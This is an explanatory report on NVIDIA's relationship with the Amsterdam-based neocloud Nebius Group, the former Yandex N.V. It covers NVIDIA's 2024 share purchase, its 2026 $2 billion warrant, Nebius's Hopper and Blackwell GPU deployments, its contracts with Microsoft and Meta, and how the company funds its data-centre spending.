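# NVIDIA and Nebius Group: investor, chip supplier and cloud partner

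## From Yandex to NVIDIA's first investment, up to December 2024

Nebius Group is a Nasdaq-listed cloud-computing company based in Amsterdam. It buys graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing in training and running AI models, from NVIDIA, the Californian company that dominates the GPU market. Nebius installs the chips in data centres in Europe and the United States and rents out their computing power. NVIDIA also certifies Nebius as a cloud partner and owns part of it. NVIDIA bought its first Nebius shares in December 2024, for about $25 million, and in March 2026 it agreed to invest another $2 billion, as Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Invests $2 Billion in Nebius for New Data Center Deal* (2026) reported. Critics object to NVIDIA funding the companies that buy its chips. Whether that objection applies to Nebius depends a good deal on who paid whom, how much, and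 when.

### What a neocloud buys and sells

A neocloud is a company whose main business is renting out GPU computing power. CoreWeave is the best-known American example. Nebius counts CoreWeave, Crusoe and Lambda among its direct competitors. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also rent out GPUs, but as one product among hundreds.

The GPUs are the main purchase, but on their own they are not much use for training a large model. Training splits the work over hundreds or thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so a slow connection leaves expensive chips idle. Nebius links its GPUs with InfiniBand, a fast networking system that NVIDIA also sells, according to Nebius' annual report for 2024, *Form 20-F* (2025). It designs its own servers and racks. It also needs buildings with a lot of electricity, which it gets in three ways: building on its own land, having a developer put up a building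 to its design, or leasing space in an existing data centre (co-location). Leasing is the quickest, and Nebius relied on it heavily in 2024.

Nebius sells time on GPUs. A developer can rent a single GPU, and a larger customer can rent a cluster of thousands, with software that schedules jobs and keeps training going when a machine fails. Since late 2024 Nebius has also run AI Studio, which hosts open AI models and charges by the amount of text they process rather than by the GPU-hour. Most early customers were AI start-ups and independent developers, and most signed up for fairly short periods.

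Nebius had no real alternative to NVIDIA as a supplier. It told shareholders that it relied on NVIDIA for its GPUs, and warned that NVIDIA might run short, set tougher terms or serve other customers first, and that Nebius might not find a substitute in time, or at all. Most AI developers write their software for NVIDIA's chips, so a neocloud that switched to another make would also have to persuade its customers to switch.

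Nebius pays for chips and buildings before it collects any rent from them. In 2024 its capital expenditure (spending on lasting assets, here mostly GPUs and data-centre hardware) was $807.7 million, nearly twelve times the $68.3 million its cloud business took in. The hardware also loses value while the company looks for customers. Nebius writes its GPUs off over four years, so $100 million of chips must earn $25 million a year to cover their own cost, before paying for electricity, premises or staff.

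A neocloud can fill the gap by selling shares, borrowing, or asking customers to prepay for computing power. In September 2025, Nebius sold shares and notes at the same time to pay for more computing hardware, land and data-centre space. In 2024 it had almost no debt and did not yet need much, because it had just sold most of Yandex, a Russian internet company.

### What remained of Yandex

Nebius is the new name of Yandex N.V., the Dutch parent of the Russian search company Yandex. Yandex N.V. listed its shares on Nasdaq in May 2011, and Nasdaq suspended trading in them in February 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine. Two years later the parent agreed to sell all its Russian businesses to a consortium of Russian investors, and the sale closed in two steps, in May and July 2024. TNW's *Nvidia, Accel back Netherlands-based AI firm Nebius in $700M deal* valued the sale at $5.4 billion and called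 it the largest corporate exit from Russia since the full-scale invasion.

The parent gave up more than 95% of its revenue, assets and employees. It kept a data centre at Mäntsälä in Finland, a 28% stake in the database company ClickHouse, and three smaller businesses (in self-driving vehicles, data labelling and online training). It also kept more than a thousand former Yandex staff, many of them engineers. About 400 of the engineers were working on AI infrastructure by December 2024.

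Yandex N.V. also received cash, though less than the headline price suggests. The buyers paid $2,458 million at the first closing and $184 million at the second, but the businesses they took over held $1,175 million in cash. The company's net gain in cash was therefore about $1.5 billion. The buyers paid much of the rest of the price in Yandex N.V.'s own shares, which the company put into its treasury. It used some of them within months.

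The company took the name Nebius Group in August 2024, with Yandex's co-founder Arkady Volozh as chief executive. Trading in its shares resumed on 21 October, after a break of two years and eight months. The resumption mattered for the company's building plans as well as for its shareholders, because investors are reluctant to buy new shares in a company whose existing shares nobody can trade.

### The Hopper clusters

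Hopper is the generation of NVIDIA data-centre GPUs before Blackwell. It includes the H100 and the later H200, which has more memory. Nebius installed its first GPUs in late 2023, while the Russian sale was still under negotiation, and added them much faster after the sale closed. News reports from autumn 2024 tend to mix clusters that customers could already use with clusters for which Nebius had only signed a lease, so the table separates the two.

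| Site | Hopper chips | Agreement for the site | Position in mid-December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mäntsälä, Finland (own site) | H100s in the ISEG supercomputer | April 2015 | Running, with GPUs since late 2023 |
| Paris (leased space) | H200s | July 2024 | Running; cluster installed by late September 2024 |
| Kansas City, Missouri (leased space) | H200s | November 2024 | Announced; started in early 2025 |
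| Keflavik, Iceland (leased space) | "Thousands of GPUs" | December 2024 | Signed only |

Mäntsälä is the only site in the table that dates from the Yandex years. Nebius owns the land and manages the power supply there, and its engineers designed the building to run without refrigerated cooling. The servers tolerate air at 40°C. Their waste heat, 15,000 to 20,000 megawatt-hours a year, warms local homes. Nebius describes the supercomputer at the site as one of the most energy-efficient in Europe.

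Nebius's first leased site was in Paris. The company signed the agreement in the month the Russian sale closed, and about two months later it had a cluster there, in a building owned by the data-centre operator Equinix. In October it launched a rebuilt version of its cloud platform, offering H100s and H200s.

Nebius's Kansas City cluster was still only planned when NVIDIA bought its shares in Nebius. The company had announced 5 megawatts of H200s in a building that belongs to a local operator, Patmos, and Volozh told reporters that more than half of Nebius's clients were in the United States. The cluster did not start running until early 2025. At the end of March 2025, Nebius had about 30,000 GPUs and about 45 megawatts of connected power across all its sites, or roughly 1.5 kilowatts per GPU. At that rate, Kansas City would have started with about 3,300 GPUs, though this is a rough estimate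 because some of the 45 megawatts may have been unused.

The most reliable count available of Nebius's Hopper fleet is 30,000 GPUs, most of them H200s. That count dates from more than three months after the share sale, when the Kansas City site had already opened, so the fleet was presumably smaller when NVIDIA invested in December 2024.

### The $700 million share sale

On 2 December 2024 Nebius agreed to sell 33,333,334 shares at $21 each in a private placement, a sale to a small group of chosen investors rather than to the public. Nebius named three participants: the venture capital firm Accel, NVIDIA, and accounts managed by Orbis Investments. The price was about 3% above the shares' average since trading resumed, so the investors did not get a discount for buying in bulk. The sale closed on 12 December and raised $700 million, before $32.5 million in costs.

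Nebius' *Form 6-K* (2024) records that the company delivered existing shares from its treasury, where it had put the stock it got back in the Russian sale. In effect, five months after the final closing, Nebius turned some of the shares it had accepted as payment into dollars. Dutch tax law treats the return of a company's own shares as a repurchase, with a 15% withholding tax unless the company holds them only temporarily. Nebius had now used some of the shares to raise money and some to reward staff. It set aside $180.9 million for the tax in the last quarter of 2024 and paid it in February 2025.

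Nebius said it would use the proceeds of the sale to expand its large GPU clusters, cloud platform and developer tools, with extra capacity in the United States and other main markets. It had already committed to investing $1 billion by mid-2025. Volozh said the new money gave the company "additional firepower to do it faster and on a larger scale."

In the same announcement, the board dropped a plan to buy back shares. In August 2024 shareholders had authorised the company to repurchase up to 81 million shares at no more than $10.50 each, which was each share's portion of the cash left from the Russian sale. The buyback was meant to give a way out to investors who had bought shares in a Russian search engine, had been unable to sell them since February 2022, and now owned part of an AI start-up. By December they no longer needed it, because they could sell on Nasdaq for about twice the buyback's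 maximum price.

Multiplying the two figures gives a maximum buyback cost of $850 million. Dropping the buyback therefore kept more money available for data centres, in theory, than the placement raised. With both sums available, Nebius narrowed its forecast for annualised revenue at the end of 2025 to between $750 million and $1 billion. Annualised revenue here means the last month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

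Nebius would not have run short of money immediately without the placement, so the investment by NVIDIA and others was not a rescue. Nebius finished 2024 with $2,449.6 million in cash. Without the net proceeds, it would still have had almost $1.8 billion, enough for about a year and a half at its 2024 rate of spending on operations and equipment combined. However, it wanted to spend much faster than that.

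### NVIDIA's part in it

NVIDIA, like other large investors, must report its holdings of US-listed shares to the American securities regulator every quarter. NVIDIA's *Form 13F* (2025), dated 14 February 2025, lists holdings in five companies, including 1,190,476 Nebius shares valued at $32,976,185.

NVIDIA's 1,190,476 shares are the most whole shares that $25 million could buy at $21 each, for a total of $24,999,996. That would be a strange coincidence if NVIDIA had bought some of them at other times or prices. It is safe to conclude that NVIDIA spent $25 million in the placement, at $21 a share, and had no other Nebius shares at the end of the year.

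Bloomberg later valued the stake at $33 million, which is also correct, but for a different date. Investors fill in this form using market prices on the last day of the quarter. On 31 December 2024, a Nebius share was priced at $27.70, almost a third above the placement price, so NVIDIA's 1,190,476 shares were worth $33 million. 13Foresight, a site that tracks these filings, lists the stake at $25.1 million in March 2025 and $65.9 million in June. The number of shares stayed the same through the end of that year, so the increase came from the share price and not from new investment by NVIDIA.

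After the placement Nebius had 235,454,418 shares outstanding, so NVIDIA owned 0.51% of the company. It had only about 0.2% of the votes, because Nebius has a second class of shares that carry ten votes each. A trust for Volozh and his family held most of those shares, which gave it about 55% of all votes.

Even so, TNW described the deal as "led by Nvidia, Accel, and asset manager Orbis," and other reports used similar words. A lead investor normally negotiates the terms, invests the largest sum or close to it, and often takes a board seat. NVIDIA supplied 3.6% of the money, and the other investors supplied the remaining $675 million. Accel partner Matt Weigand became a board observer and was to be nominated as a director later. Nebius wrote only of "participation" by the three named investors, as did Latham & Watkins (2024), the law firm that represented Goldman Sachs, the bank that arranged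 the sale.

The other two named investors also held far more of the company than NVIDIA. Orbis had 15.7 million shares at the end of 2024, about thirteen times as many as NVIDIA, though it may have bought some of them on the exchange. One Accel fund had 4,580,952 shares in June 2025, according to PortfolioSavvy's *Nebius Group N.V*, a summary of ownership filings. At $21 a share, that holding comes to almost exactly $96.2 million, a round sum that suggests the fund may have bought all of it in the placement. If so, the fund alone invested nearly four times as much as NVIDIA.

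Nebius contributed to the confusion. In December it named its investors in alphabetical order, starting with Accel, but when it published its annual results, Volozh put NVIDIA first, thanking "top-tier partners including NVIDIA, Accel and Orbis." At the time of the investment, Nebius had been trading again for six weeks and still had to explain its Russian past to banks and customers, so NVIDIA's name was probably worth more to it than NVIDIA's $25 million investment. Volozh told shareholders that the investors had brought validation as well as capital.

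It is less clear whether the investment also brought Nebius chips. "The deal is not about the GPUs," Volozh told Bloomberg, in remarks that TNW repeated, but he added that it showed a close relationship "which we hope will influence our pipeline." TNW interpreted the investment as giving Nebius no guaranteed supply of the upcoming Blackwell chips.

NVIDIA's $25 million investment was too small to be a significant source of money for buying NVIDIA's products. Even if Nebius had spent all of it on NVIDIA orders, it would have covered only about 3% of what Nebius spent on equipment and data centres in 2024. Nebius had also paid for nearly all of that year's spending before NVIDIA owned any shares.

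## Cloud partner status and the first Blackwell systems, 2025

NVIDIA's investment in December 2024 came with no promise of Blackwell chips, but by the end of 2025 Nebius had them in Finland, Israel, Britain and the United States. It had also signed contracts with Microsoft and Meta worth more than $20 billion. Nebius rose through NVIDIA's partner programme that year and advertised every step, but there isn't much evidence that its partner status got it the chips.

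### What a cloud partner does and gets

An NVIDIA Cloud Partner builds its data centres around NVIDIA's chips and, at the higher partnership levels, follows NVIDIA's blueprint, called a reference architecture. It covers the GPU servers, the network between them, storage, management tools and NVIDIA AI Enterprise, a software suite for training and running models. NVIDIA's specialists install the cluster, and its engineers help with later problems. NVIDIA also promotes its partners by listing them on its website and telling start-ups in its support programmes that they can ask partners for free cloud credits.

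NVIDIA does not list a supply of chips among the programme's benefits. Nebius evidently did not think it was assured of one either. In April 2025, after holding one of the programme's higher titles for three months, it warned shareholders that NVIDIA might serve other customers first.

Informal priority is harder to rule out. Globes' *Nebius to build Israel's national supercomputer* (2025) reported a belief that Nebius's close relationship with NVIDIA's top executives had moved it up the queue. The claim is unattributed, and it attributes the priority to personal ties rather than partner status. Nebius did get several Blackwell systems early, which fits the rumour, but ordering early might have had the same result.

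| Title | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred-level Cloud Partner | Before January 2025 | Level within the partner programme |
| Reference Platform Cloud Partner | January 2025 | Clusters that follow NVIDIA's blueprint |
| Exemplar Cloud, H200 | By October 2025 | More than 97% of NVIDIA's target speed |
| Exemplar Cloud, GB300 NVL72 | 2026, after March | At least 95% of the target on every benchmark |

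NVIDIA created the Reference Platform title in October 2024 for partners that run large clusters built in coordination with NVIDIA. Nebius (2025) announced its promotion to this title in its January 2025 digest, and later described itself as the first holder headquartered in Europe.

Exemplar Cloud is the title based on a measured performance test, which NVIDIA (2026) describes in its requirements for AI clouds. The provider runs NVIDIA's benchmark workloads on one uniform type of cluster and must come within 5% of a target that NVIDIA supplies, on every block of GPUs it hands over (for example, every 512). Nebius first passed on H200s. Its 20 October announcement (Nebius, 2025) lists the chip as the H100, which looks like a mistake, since NVIDIA names the H200.

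When Nebius passed again on the GB300 NVL72, it called the title an "independently verified signal" of performance. This overstates how independent the test is, because NVIDIA writes the benchmarks, sets the target, sells the hardware and owns shares in Nebius. A pass is still useful to customers because it means that Nebius's network and software waste little of the chips' performance. But the title does not distinguish Nebius from its closest rivals, since CoreWeave, Crusoe and Lambda were among the six holders NVIDIA listed in mid-2026.

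### From servers of eight GPUs to racks of 72

A Hopper server normally holds eight GPUs, which exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast direct connection between chips. If a job needs more than eight GPUs, data has to cross a slower network between servers. The GB200 NVL72 extends NVLink across a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs, so software can use them and their memory almost as one large GPU. The GB300 NVL72 has the same arrangement with an upgraded chip, Blackwell Ultra.

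Large models benefit most from GB200 racks, because they do not fit in one GPU's memory and must be split across many. NVIDIA reported that in a standard training test on Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, 512 Hopper GPUs took 269 minutes and 512 GPUs in GB200 racks took 121. Some of that gain comes from the new chip and its faster memory rather than the rack.

NVIDIA also sells Blackwell GPUs on boards of eight, the HGX B200 and HGX B300, which other companies build into servers of their own design. Nebius put B300s into its own air-cooled "Gen5" servers at its British site, according to BeBeez's *Nebius launches Nvidia GPU cluster in London, UK* (2025). NVIDIA designs most of the NVL72 rack itself, so Nebius's hardware engineers have less to decide when using one.

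Blackwell chips need more electricity than Hopper chips. In early 2025 Nebius's mostly Hopper fleet had about 1.5 kilowatts of connected power per GPU. Its Israeli site has 8 megawatts for 4,000 B200s, or 2 kilowatts each, according to The Jerusalem Post. The British site has about 2.3 kilowatts per B300. At 2 kilowatts per GPU, an NVL72 rack would need more than 140 kilowatts. This is a rough estimate because site power may include cooling.

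Liquid removes that much heat from a small space far better than air. Nebius describes both its GB200 and GB300 racks as liquid-cooled. The data centre has to bring coolant to each rack and carry the heat away. Liquid cooling was a change for Nebius, whose engineers had designed the Finnish data centre around servers that tolerate warm air.

Before handing a cluster to customers, Nebius runs the hardware under heavy load to expose early faults, checks it against NVIDIA's blueprint and then puts it through long stress tests. On one 3,000-GPU cluster, it reported an average of 167,000 GPU-hours between failures. That is about one failure every 56 hours across the cluster, so a training job that lasts for weeks still has to survive interruptions.

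### Benchmark results

MLPerf, a benchmark suite from the industry body MLCommons, offers better independent evidence than NVIDIA's partner titles. Companies run the tests on their own machines, and MLCommons verifies the results.

In the September 2025 round, Nebius ran Llama 3.1 405B on one four-GPU server from a GB200 NVL72. The server produced 855.82 tokens (fragments of words) per second when all requests were available at the start, and 596.11 in a test that imitates live traffic. Both were the round's best results for that model on GB200 systems. Per GPU, the first result was 3.1 times what Nebius got from H200s.

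However, that test used only four of the rack's 72 GPUs. An eight-GPU B200 server reached 1,660 tokens per second on the same task, or about 208 per GPU, compared with 214 for the GB200. Nearly all of the improvement over Hopper therefore came from the chip, and the test barely measured the benefit of linking 72 GPUs in one rack.

The training results published in November also came from small systems. Nebius' *MLPerf® Training v5.1* reports seven first places from nine entries, none of which used more than 32 GPUs. Training Llama 3.1 8B took 85.37 minutes on eight B200s, 75.84 on eight B300s and 27.83 on 32 B200s, so four times as many B200s trained it about three times as fast. Nebius entered a complete 72-GPU rack in the training tests in June 2026, according to its *MLPerf Training v6.0 results*.

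### Where the first Blackwell systems went

Nebius (2025) promised in March that Blackwell GPUs would be generally available at its American data centres from the second quarter. The table lists the deployments with a firmer date or place.

| Site | Model | Number of GPUs | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, site not named | GB200 NVL72 | Not given | On sale from 11 June 2025 |
| Modi'in, Israel | HGX B200 | 4,000 | Opened 20 October 2025 |
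| Longcross Park, Surrey, UK | HGX B300 | 4,000, then 3,000 more | Launched early November 2025 |
| Vineland, New Jersey | B300 (outside estimate) | Not given | First delivery November 2025 |
| Mäntsälä, Finland | GB300 NVL72 | Not given | In use by December 2025 |

Nebius put GB200 racks on sale in June (Nebius, 2025). They were probably in Finland, since Nebius had taken pre-orders for Blackwell systems there. Nebius later said the GB300 racks at the Finnish site were the first in live use in Europe.

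Nebius expanded in Iceland in 2025 with Hopper chips, so Iceland does not belong in the table. *Verne strikes 10MW deal with Nebius to further expand Europe’s AI capacity* (Wady, 2025) describes a 10-megawatt cluster of H200s there.

A quarter of the site in Israel serves the national supercomputer. That share matches the 1,000 B200 GPUs reported in the Israel Innovation Authority's *Access to National Supercomputer is Open* (2026).

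The British site opened slightly later than its launch suggested. Volozh told guests at the launch that it was "real capacity, here today." In Nebius' *NBIS Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), a colleague told investors on 11 November that the capacity would come online "in the next week or so" and reach its peak by January.

New Jersey, where Nebius serves Microsoft, is the hardest site to assess. Epoch AI's *Microsoft-Nebius New Jersey* (2026) uses satellite images and company statements to estimate 50 megawatts of B300s, which would match the computing power of about 57,000 H100s and cost $1.9 billion. Nebius said on 11 November that it had just delivered the first instalment. Half of the first phase still lacked its cooling equipment in mid-December, so that instalment may have been small.

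The site's power supply is less clear. Cleanview's *Nebius Vineland*, a profile of the project, lists only about 5 megawatts from the grid and describes the on-site power plant as not yet operating. Thermal images published in March 2026 showed no heat from the building. Nebius told the Financial Times that it had delivered every instalment on time. Epoch AI classes the site as operational largely because the cooling equipment is in place, so its estimate does not show how many of the chips were running.

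### Microsoft, Meta and "sold out"

Nebius' *Commercial Agreement with Microsoft* (2025), dated 8 September, commits the company to provide dedicated GPUs at Vineland in instalments, over five years. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft turns to Nebius in nearly $20B AI infrastructure deal* (2025) put the value at $17.4 billion, or up to $19.4 billion if Microsoft takes extra capacity. Even the lower figure averages about $3.5 billion a year, more than six times the revenue Nebius expected for 2025.

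The contract helps pay for the chips needed to fulfil it. Volozh told investors that land and power make up about 1% of the cost of a data centre, the building and its equipment about 20%, and GPUs about 80%. The Israeli site closely matches this split, with $300 million of GPUs and $80 million of construction. Nebius therefore secures land early, when it is cheap, and buys GPUs only once it has a contract or can clearly see demand.

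Microsoft has paid $6.958 billion upfront, or 40% of the basic contract value, according to Cleanview. Nebius bills Microsoft monthly for the rest once it has installed and handed over each batch of GPUs. It also planned to borrow against the contract. If Nebius misses a delivery date, uses up a grace period and cannot offer other capacity, Microsoft may cancel that batch. A late shipment from NVIDIA could therefore cost Nebius revenue it was counting on.

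According to its full-year results, Nebius spent $4,066 million on property and equipment in 2025, about five times as much as in 2024. But the Microsoft contract had no material effect on revenue that year. Nebius scheduled all the contract's remaining instalments for 2026, more than half of them in the second half, and did not expect a full year of revenue from it until 2027.

Nebius (2025) announced a smaller contract with Meta on 11 November, worth about $3 billion over five years. Nebius planned to install this capacity more quickly, within three months (TechInformed, 2025). Volozh said Meta would probably have bought more if Nebius had had more capacity to sell.

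Nebius said in the same week that it had "sold out" its available capacity, meaning that customers had taken all the GPUs it had ready and that it had sold its new capacity in Britain, Israel and Finland before switching it on. It planned to build far more than it had sold, and expected to have contracts for 2.5 gigawatts of power by the end of 2026. Customers can reserve GPUs well before they use them, so sold-out capacity is not necessarily in use.

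Nebius's sales chief said the company had found $4 billion of potential business in the third quarter and could accept only part of it. Only Nebius's managers could see how many customers were waiting, but revenue rose quickly when new capacity arrived, which supports the claim. Annualised revenue from the core business was $551 million at the end of September and, according to StatementDog's *Nebius Group NV (NBIS) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, more than $1.2 billion at the end of December.

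Volozh blamed the shortage not only on chips but also on building permits, other supplies and the amount of capital Nebius could deploy, so extra chips from NVIDIA would not have ended it by themselves.

### NVIDIA as a sales channel and a customer

NVIDIA sends customers to Nebius through two platforms for developers. One, DGX Cloud Lepton, lets developers find GPUs from many cloud companies in one place. NVIDIA lists Nebius among those companies, along with Amazon Web Services, Mistral AI, Nscale and others. Nebius began offering B200s through Lepton in 2025, and Hopper GPUs through the other platform, Brev. The two platforms probably added little to Nebius's revenue that year, since it was already turning customers away.

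NVIDIA also rents GPUs from some of its cloud partners to run DGX Cloud, its own cloud service. It calls this "offtake" and wrote its 2026 requirements mainly for the partners that supply it. These partners must respond to a critical fault within 15 minutes, for example, and NVIDIA expects them to offer the same services to all their customers.

Nebius has hosted DGX Cloud at least once. In 2025, the research group LMArena used it to train a system that directs each user's question to the most suitable AI model. Nebius said the work ran "via NVIDIA DGX Cloud on Nebius." NVIDIA probably paid for the GPUs, though Nebius did not say so or say how many there were. The training took four days, so any payment would have been tiny compared with Nebius's five-year contract with Microsoft.

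## The $2 billion investment and its results, 2026

Nebius began 2026 with more orders than it had the computing power to fill and most of its Microsoft contract still to deliver. On 11 March, NVIDIA agreed to invest $2 billion in Nebius, eighty times what it had paid for its first shares in the company.

### The agreement of 11 March

This time NVIDIA bought a pre-funded warrant instead of shares. A pre-funded warrant is a right, paid for almost entirely in advance, to receive shares later for a nominal price. According to Nebius's report to the American securities regulator, the warrant covers 21,065,936 class A shares at $0.0001 each, so exercising all of it would cost NVIDIA about $2,107. NVIDIA paid $2 billion up front, or about $94.94 a share.

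NVIDIA paid less than 2% below the market price. Bloomberg Law reported Nebius shares up 15% at $110.82 on the morning of the announcement, which implies they had closed at about $96 the day before. By mid-morning, the shares NVIDIA was entitled to were worth about $335 million more than it had paid.

Nebius does not have to repay the $2 billion or pay interest on it. The company said it would spend the money on its cloud platform and on data centres built from scratch on new sites.

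Nebius attached the press release to its report but not the contract, so the terms are public only in summary. For six months, NVIDIA could not sell or pledge the warrant or the shares without Nebius's written consent. The summary includes no board seat for NVIDIA, no special voting rights and no duty for Nebius to buy NVIDIA chips. A warrant normally carries no votes until its owner exercises it. The contract could still include a purchase commitment, but NVIDIA hardly needed one because Nebius was going to buy its chips anyway.

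The two companies also agreed to work together in four areas:

- **Data-centre design.** Nebius gets design documents, technical reviews, early hardware samples and help with starting systems up.
- **Inference.** The companies will build software for inference (running trained models to answer users' requests) and for AI agents.
- **Deployment.** Nebius will be an early user of several generations of NVIDIA hardware, starting with Rubin, the generation after Blackwell.
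- **Fleet management.** Nebius will use NVIDIA's software to monitor the health of its GPUs.

The early samples are probably the most useful part for Nebius, because it designs many of its own servers and can start testing them before the chips ship in volume. But the announcement doesn't specify chip quantities, delivery dates or prices. NVIDIA promised to "support" early adoption, which is more than it offered in December 2024 but well short of guaranteed supply.

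The stated aim is for Nebius to deploy more than 5 gigawatts of NVIDIA systems by the end of 2030. In March 2025, Nebius had about 45 megawatts connected, less than 1% of that amount.

At about $40 million per megawatt, 5 gigawatts would cost roughly $200 billion, and NVIDIA's $2 billion would pay for about 1% of it. Nebius's newest contracts bring in more than $25 million a year per megawatt, and revenue on comparable contracts takes about 19 months to match the capital spent, according to ServerNews' *+571 % к выручке за год, капзатраты $40–$45 млрд и безубыточность* (2026), a Russian trade-press report on the third quarter. Together these figures imply the cost of about $40 million per megawatt. Epoch AI's estimate for the New Jersey site, $1.9 billion for 50 megawatts, is similar at $38 million per megawatt.

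### The 9.3% stake disclosed in July

On 20 July NVIDIA reported that it owned 9.3% of Nebius, or about 22.26 million shares. Nebius shares rose more than 7% before the market opened, according to The Moscow Times' *Nvidia Reveals 9.3% Stake in AI Cloud Firm Nebius, Sending Shares Higher* (2026). They closed on 21 July up 18.78% at $216.92, Insider Monkey reported in *Nebius (NBIS) Soars on Nvidia 9.3% Stake*.

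The 22.26 million shares in the July filing are the 21,065,936 covered by the March warrant plus the 1,190,476 NVIDIA already had from the December 2024 placement. These add up to 22,256,412, so NVIDIA had not bought anything new.

The filing came four months after the deal because of how American law defines ownership. An investor must report when its beneficial ownership passes 5% of a class of shares, and beneficial ownership includes shares the investor has the right to acquire within 60 days. In July NVIDIA gave 11 September as the earliest date on which it could exercise the warrant. Its reportable stake therefore rose from about half a percent to 9.3% on 13 July, 60 days before that date, although no shares had changed hands. Investors normally have five business days to file, and NVIDIA filed on the fifth, 20 July.

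Nebius wrote in its March report that NVIDIA could exercise the warrant at any time from the day of issue, "subject to certain conditions." The six-month wait was presumably one of those conditions. If NVIDIA had been free to exercise the warrant at once, it would have passed 5% on 11 March and its filing would have been due on 18 March.

Nebius's class A shares rose by about $34 each on 21 July, adding more than $7 billion to their total value, over three times what NVIDIA had invested. Some buyers presumably mistook the filing for a new purchase. The shares had also risen on the two previous days, so the filing may not account for all of the gain. At the closing price on 21 July, NVIDIA's whole holding, for which it had paid $2.025 billion, was worth $4.8 billion.

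NVIDIA also has less voting power than the 9.3% figure suggests, because the calculation leaves out the class B shares, which carry ten votes each and mostly belong to Volozh's family trust. If the number of class B shares is still near its 2024 level, NVIDIA would have about 4% of the votes after exercising the whole warrant.

NVIDIA has been free to exercise the warrant since 11 September, but it is unclear whether it has. Exercising makes little financial difference, because NVIDIA has already paid and the warrant has no fixed expiry date. It would, however, give NVIDIA votes and make the shares easier to sell. The ban on resale ended on the same day, though US law still requires NVIDIA to register the new shares or qualify for an exemption before selling them.

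### Rubin and the second Meta contract

Five days after the NVIDIA deal, Nebius (2026) announced its largest contract tied to Rubin. Meta agreed to pay $12 billion over five years for dedicated computing power at several sites. The sites will use Vera Rubin, a platform that combines NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs with its Vera central processors. Nebius called this one of the first large-scale deployments of the platform. The contract is four times the size of the one Meta signed in November 2025.

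Meta also committed to buy up to $15 billion of additional "available" capacity in certain future Nebius clusters. The word "available" suggests that Nebius can offer those clusters to other customers first and that Meta will buy what is left. If so, Meta may end up paying much less than $15 billion. The commitment would then mainly help Nebius borrow, since lenders worry less about empty data centres when Meta has promised to buy unsold capacity.

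Nebius is to start delivering the Rubin systems to Meta in early 2027, so by December 2026 its biggest Rubin order had not yet earned money. Its growth in 2026 almost certainly came from Blackwell and older chips.

In June, Nebius (2026) announced three more British sites, all with the latest generations of NVIDIA systems. It put the cost of four sites at about £1.7 billion. At recent exchange rates, that is more than NVIDIA's entire $2 billion investment, and Britain is one of several countries where Nebius is building.

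### NVIDIA's money next to everyone else's

Nebius expects capital expenditure of about $27 billion in 2026, up from an earlier forecast of $20 billion to $25 billion. The table compares its main sources of new money with that figure.

| Source | Amount | Share of $27 billion |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's warrant, March | $2.0 billion | 7.4% |
| Convertible notes, March | $4.3 billion | 15.9% |
| Customer prepayments, full-year estimate | $10 billion | 37.0% |

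In the third quarter, Nebius spent $7.30 billion on equipment and other long-lived assets, or about $79 million a day. NVIDIA's $2 billion would cover 25 days of spending at that rate. The investment was still more than twice as large as NVIDIA's first, relative to Nebius's annual spending.

Customers supplied five times as much money as NVIDIA. In August, management said that prepayments on four large new contracts would cover 50% to 60% of the related capital expenditure, according to 金融界's *Nebius(NBIS.US)Q2电话会* (2026), a Chinese report on the earnings call. ServerNews put the figure at more than 100% for contracts signed in the third quarter that met Nebius's criteria, which means those customers pay for all of the equipment before using it. Nebius did not get such terms from every customer, but some wanted GPUs badly enough to accept them.

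A customer's prepayment is a kind of debt, because Nebius owes computing power in return and earns the money only by delivering it. NVIDIA's $2 billion carries no such obligation, and it reduces the risk to lenders, who are paid before shareholders. The investment is therefore somewhat more important than the 7.4% suggests.

On 20 March, nine days after the NVIDIA deal, Nebius completed a sale of about $4.3 billion in convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares (Nebius, 2026). The notes pay 1.25% or 2.625% a year, depending on when they fall due. Lenders accept such low rates because they hope to profit from a rising share price, and the NVIDIA deal had just pushed the price up. But Meta's contract was announced between the two deals, so it is hard to tell how much of the lenders' enthusiasm was due to NVIDIA.

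Interest cost Nebius $112.5 million in the third quarter, according to 金融界's *股价跳水！Nebius(NBIS.US)全年营收指引不及预期、明年资本开支指引超400亿美元，难缓AI支出融资担忧* (2026). Even at the higher rate, interest payments on the $4.3 billion of notes would be about $28 million a quarter, so other debt and accounting charges must explain the rest.

Nebius's operating business has so far funded little of its construction. In the first nine months of 2026, the company had adjusted EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and some other items) of $831.5 million, according to Telecompaper's *Nebius revenue jumps 571 percent to USD 981 million in Q3* (2026). Capital expenditure over the same months was $15.43 billion, more than eighteen times as much.

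### Fast growth and late buildings

Third-quarter revenue was $980.8 million, nearly seven times the figure a year earlier. EconoTimes' *Nebius Reports $980.8 Million in Q3 Revenue, Up 68% From Q2* (2026) reported that this was 68% higher than in the second quarter. Nebius made an operating profit of $50.4 million but had a net loss of $37.5 million because of interest and a one-off cost of $49.5 million for persuading holders of convertible notes to exchange them for shares.

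Revenue growth looks much slower in the fourth quarter. Nebius now expects 2026 revenue near the bottom of its range of $3.0 billion to $3.4 billion. Its revenue through September was $1.96 billion, which leaves a little over $1 billion for the fourth quarter, about 6% more than in the third.

Data centre delays, reported in Tech.eu's *Nebius sees profits leap, hit by data centre delays* (2026), are a large part of the reason. Nebius has postponed some space in other companies' data centres to the first half of 2027, including later stages of the New Jersey project. Microsoft has some right to cancel late capacity there, but management said the affected customer contracts remained in force.

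In August, Nebius was still aiming for annualised revenue of $7 billion to $9 billion at the end of 2026. That target is hard to reconcile with the new forecast, because even $7 billion would require $583 million of revenue in December, more than half of what the forecast implies for the whole quarter.

Nebius's problem does not seem to be a lack of demand. At the end of September, it had about $38.7 billion of contracted work still to deliver, up from $37.5 billion three months earlier. Microsoft and Meta probably account for most of that, because the basic Microsoft contract and the two Meta contracts were worth about $32 billion when signed, and Nebius had delivered only a small part of them.

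Nebius also reported more than $12 billion of new contracts since the start of July. The September total rose by only $1.2 billion, and the quarter's revenue is too small to explain the difference. Nebius must have signed most of the contracts in October and November, or left them out of the total for some other reason.

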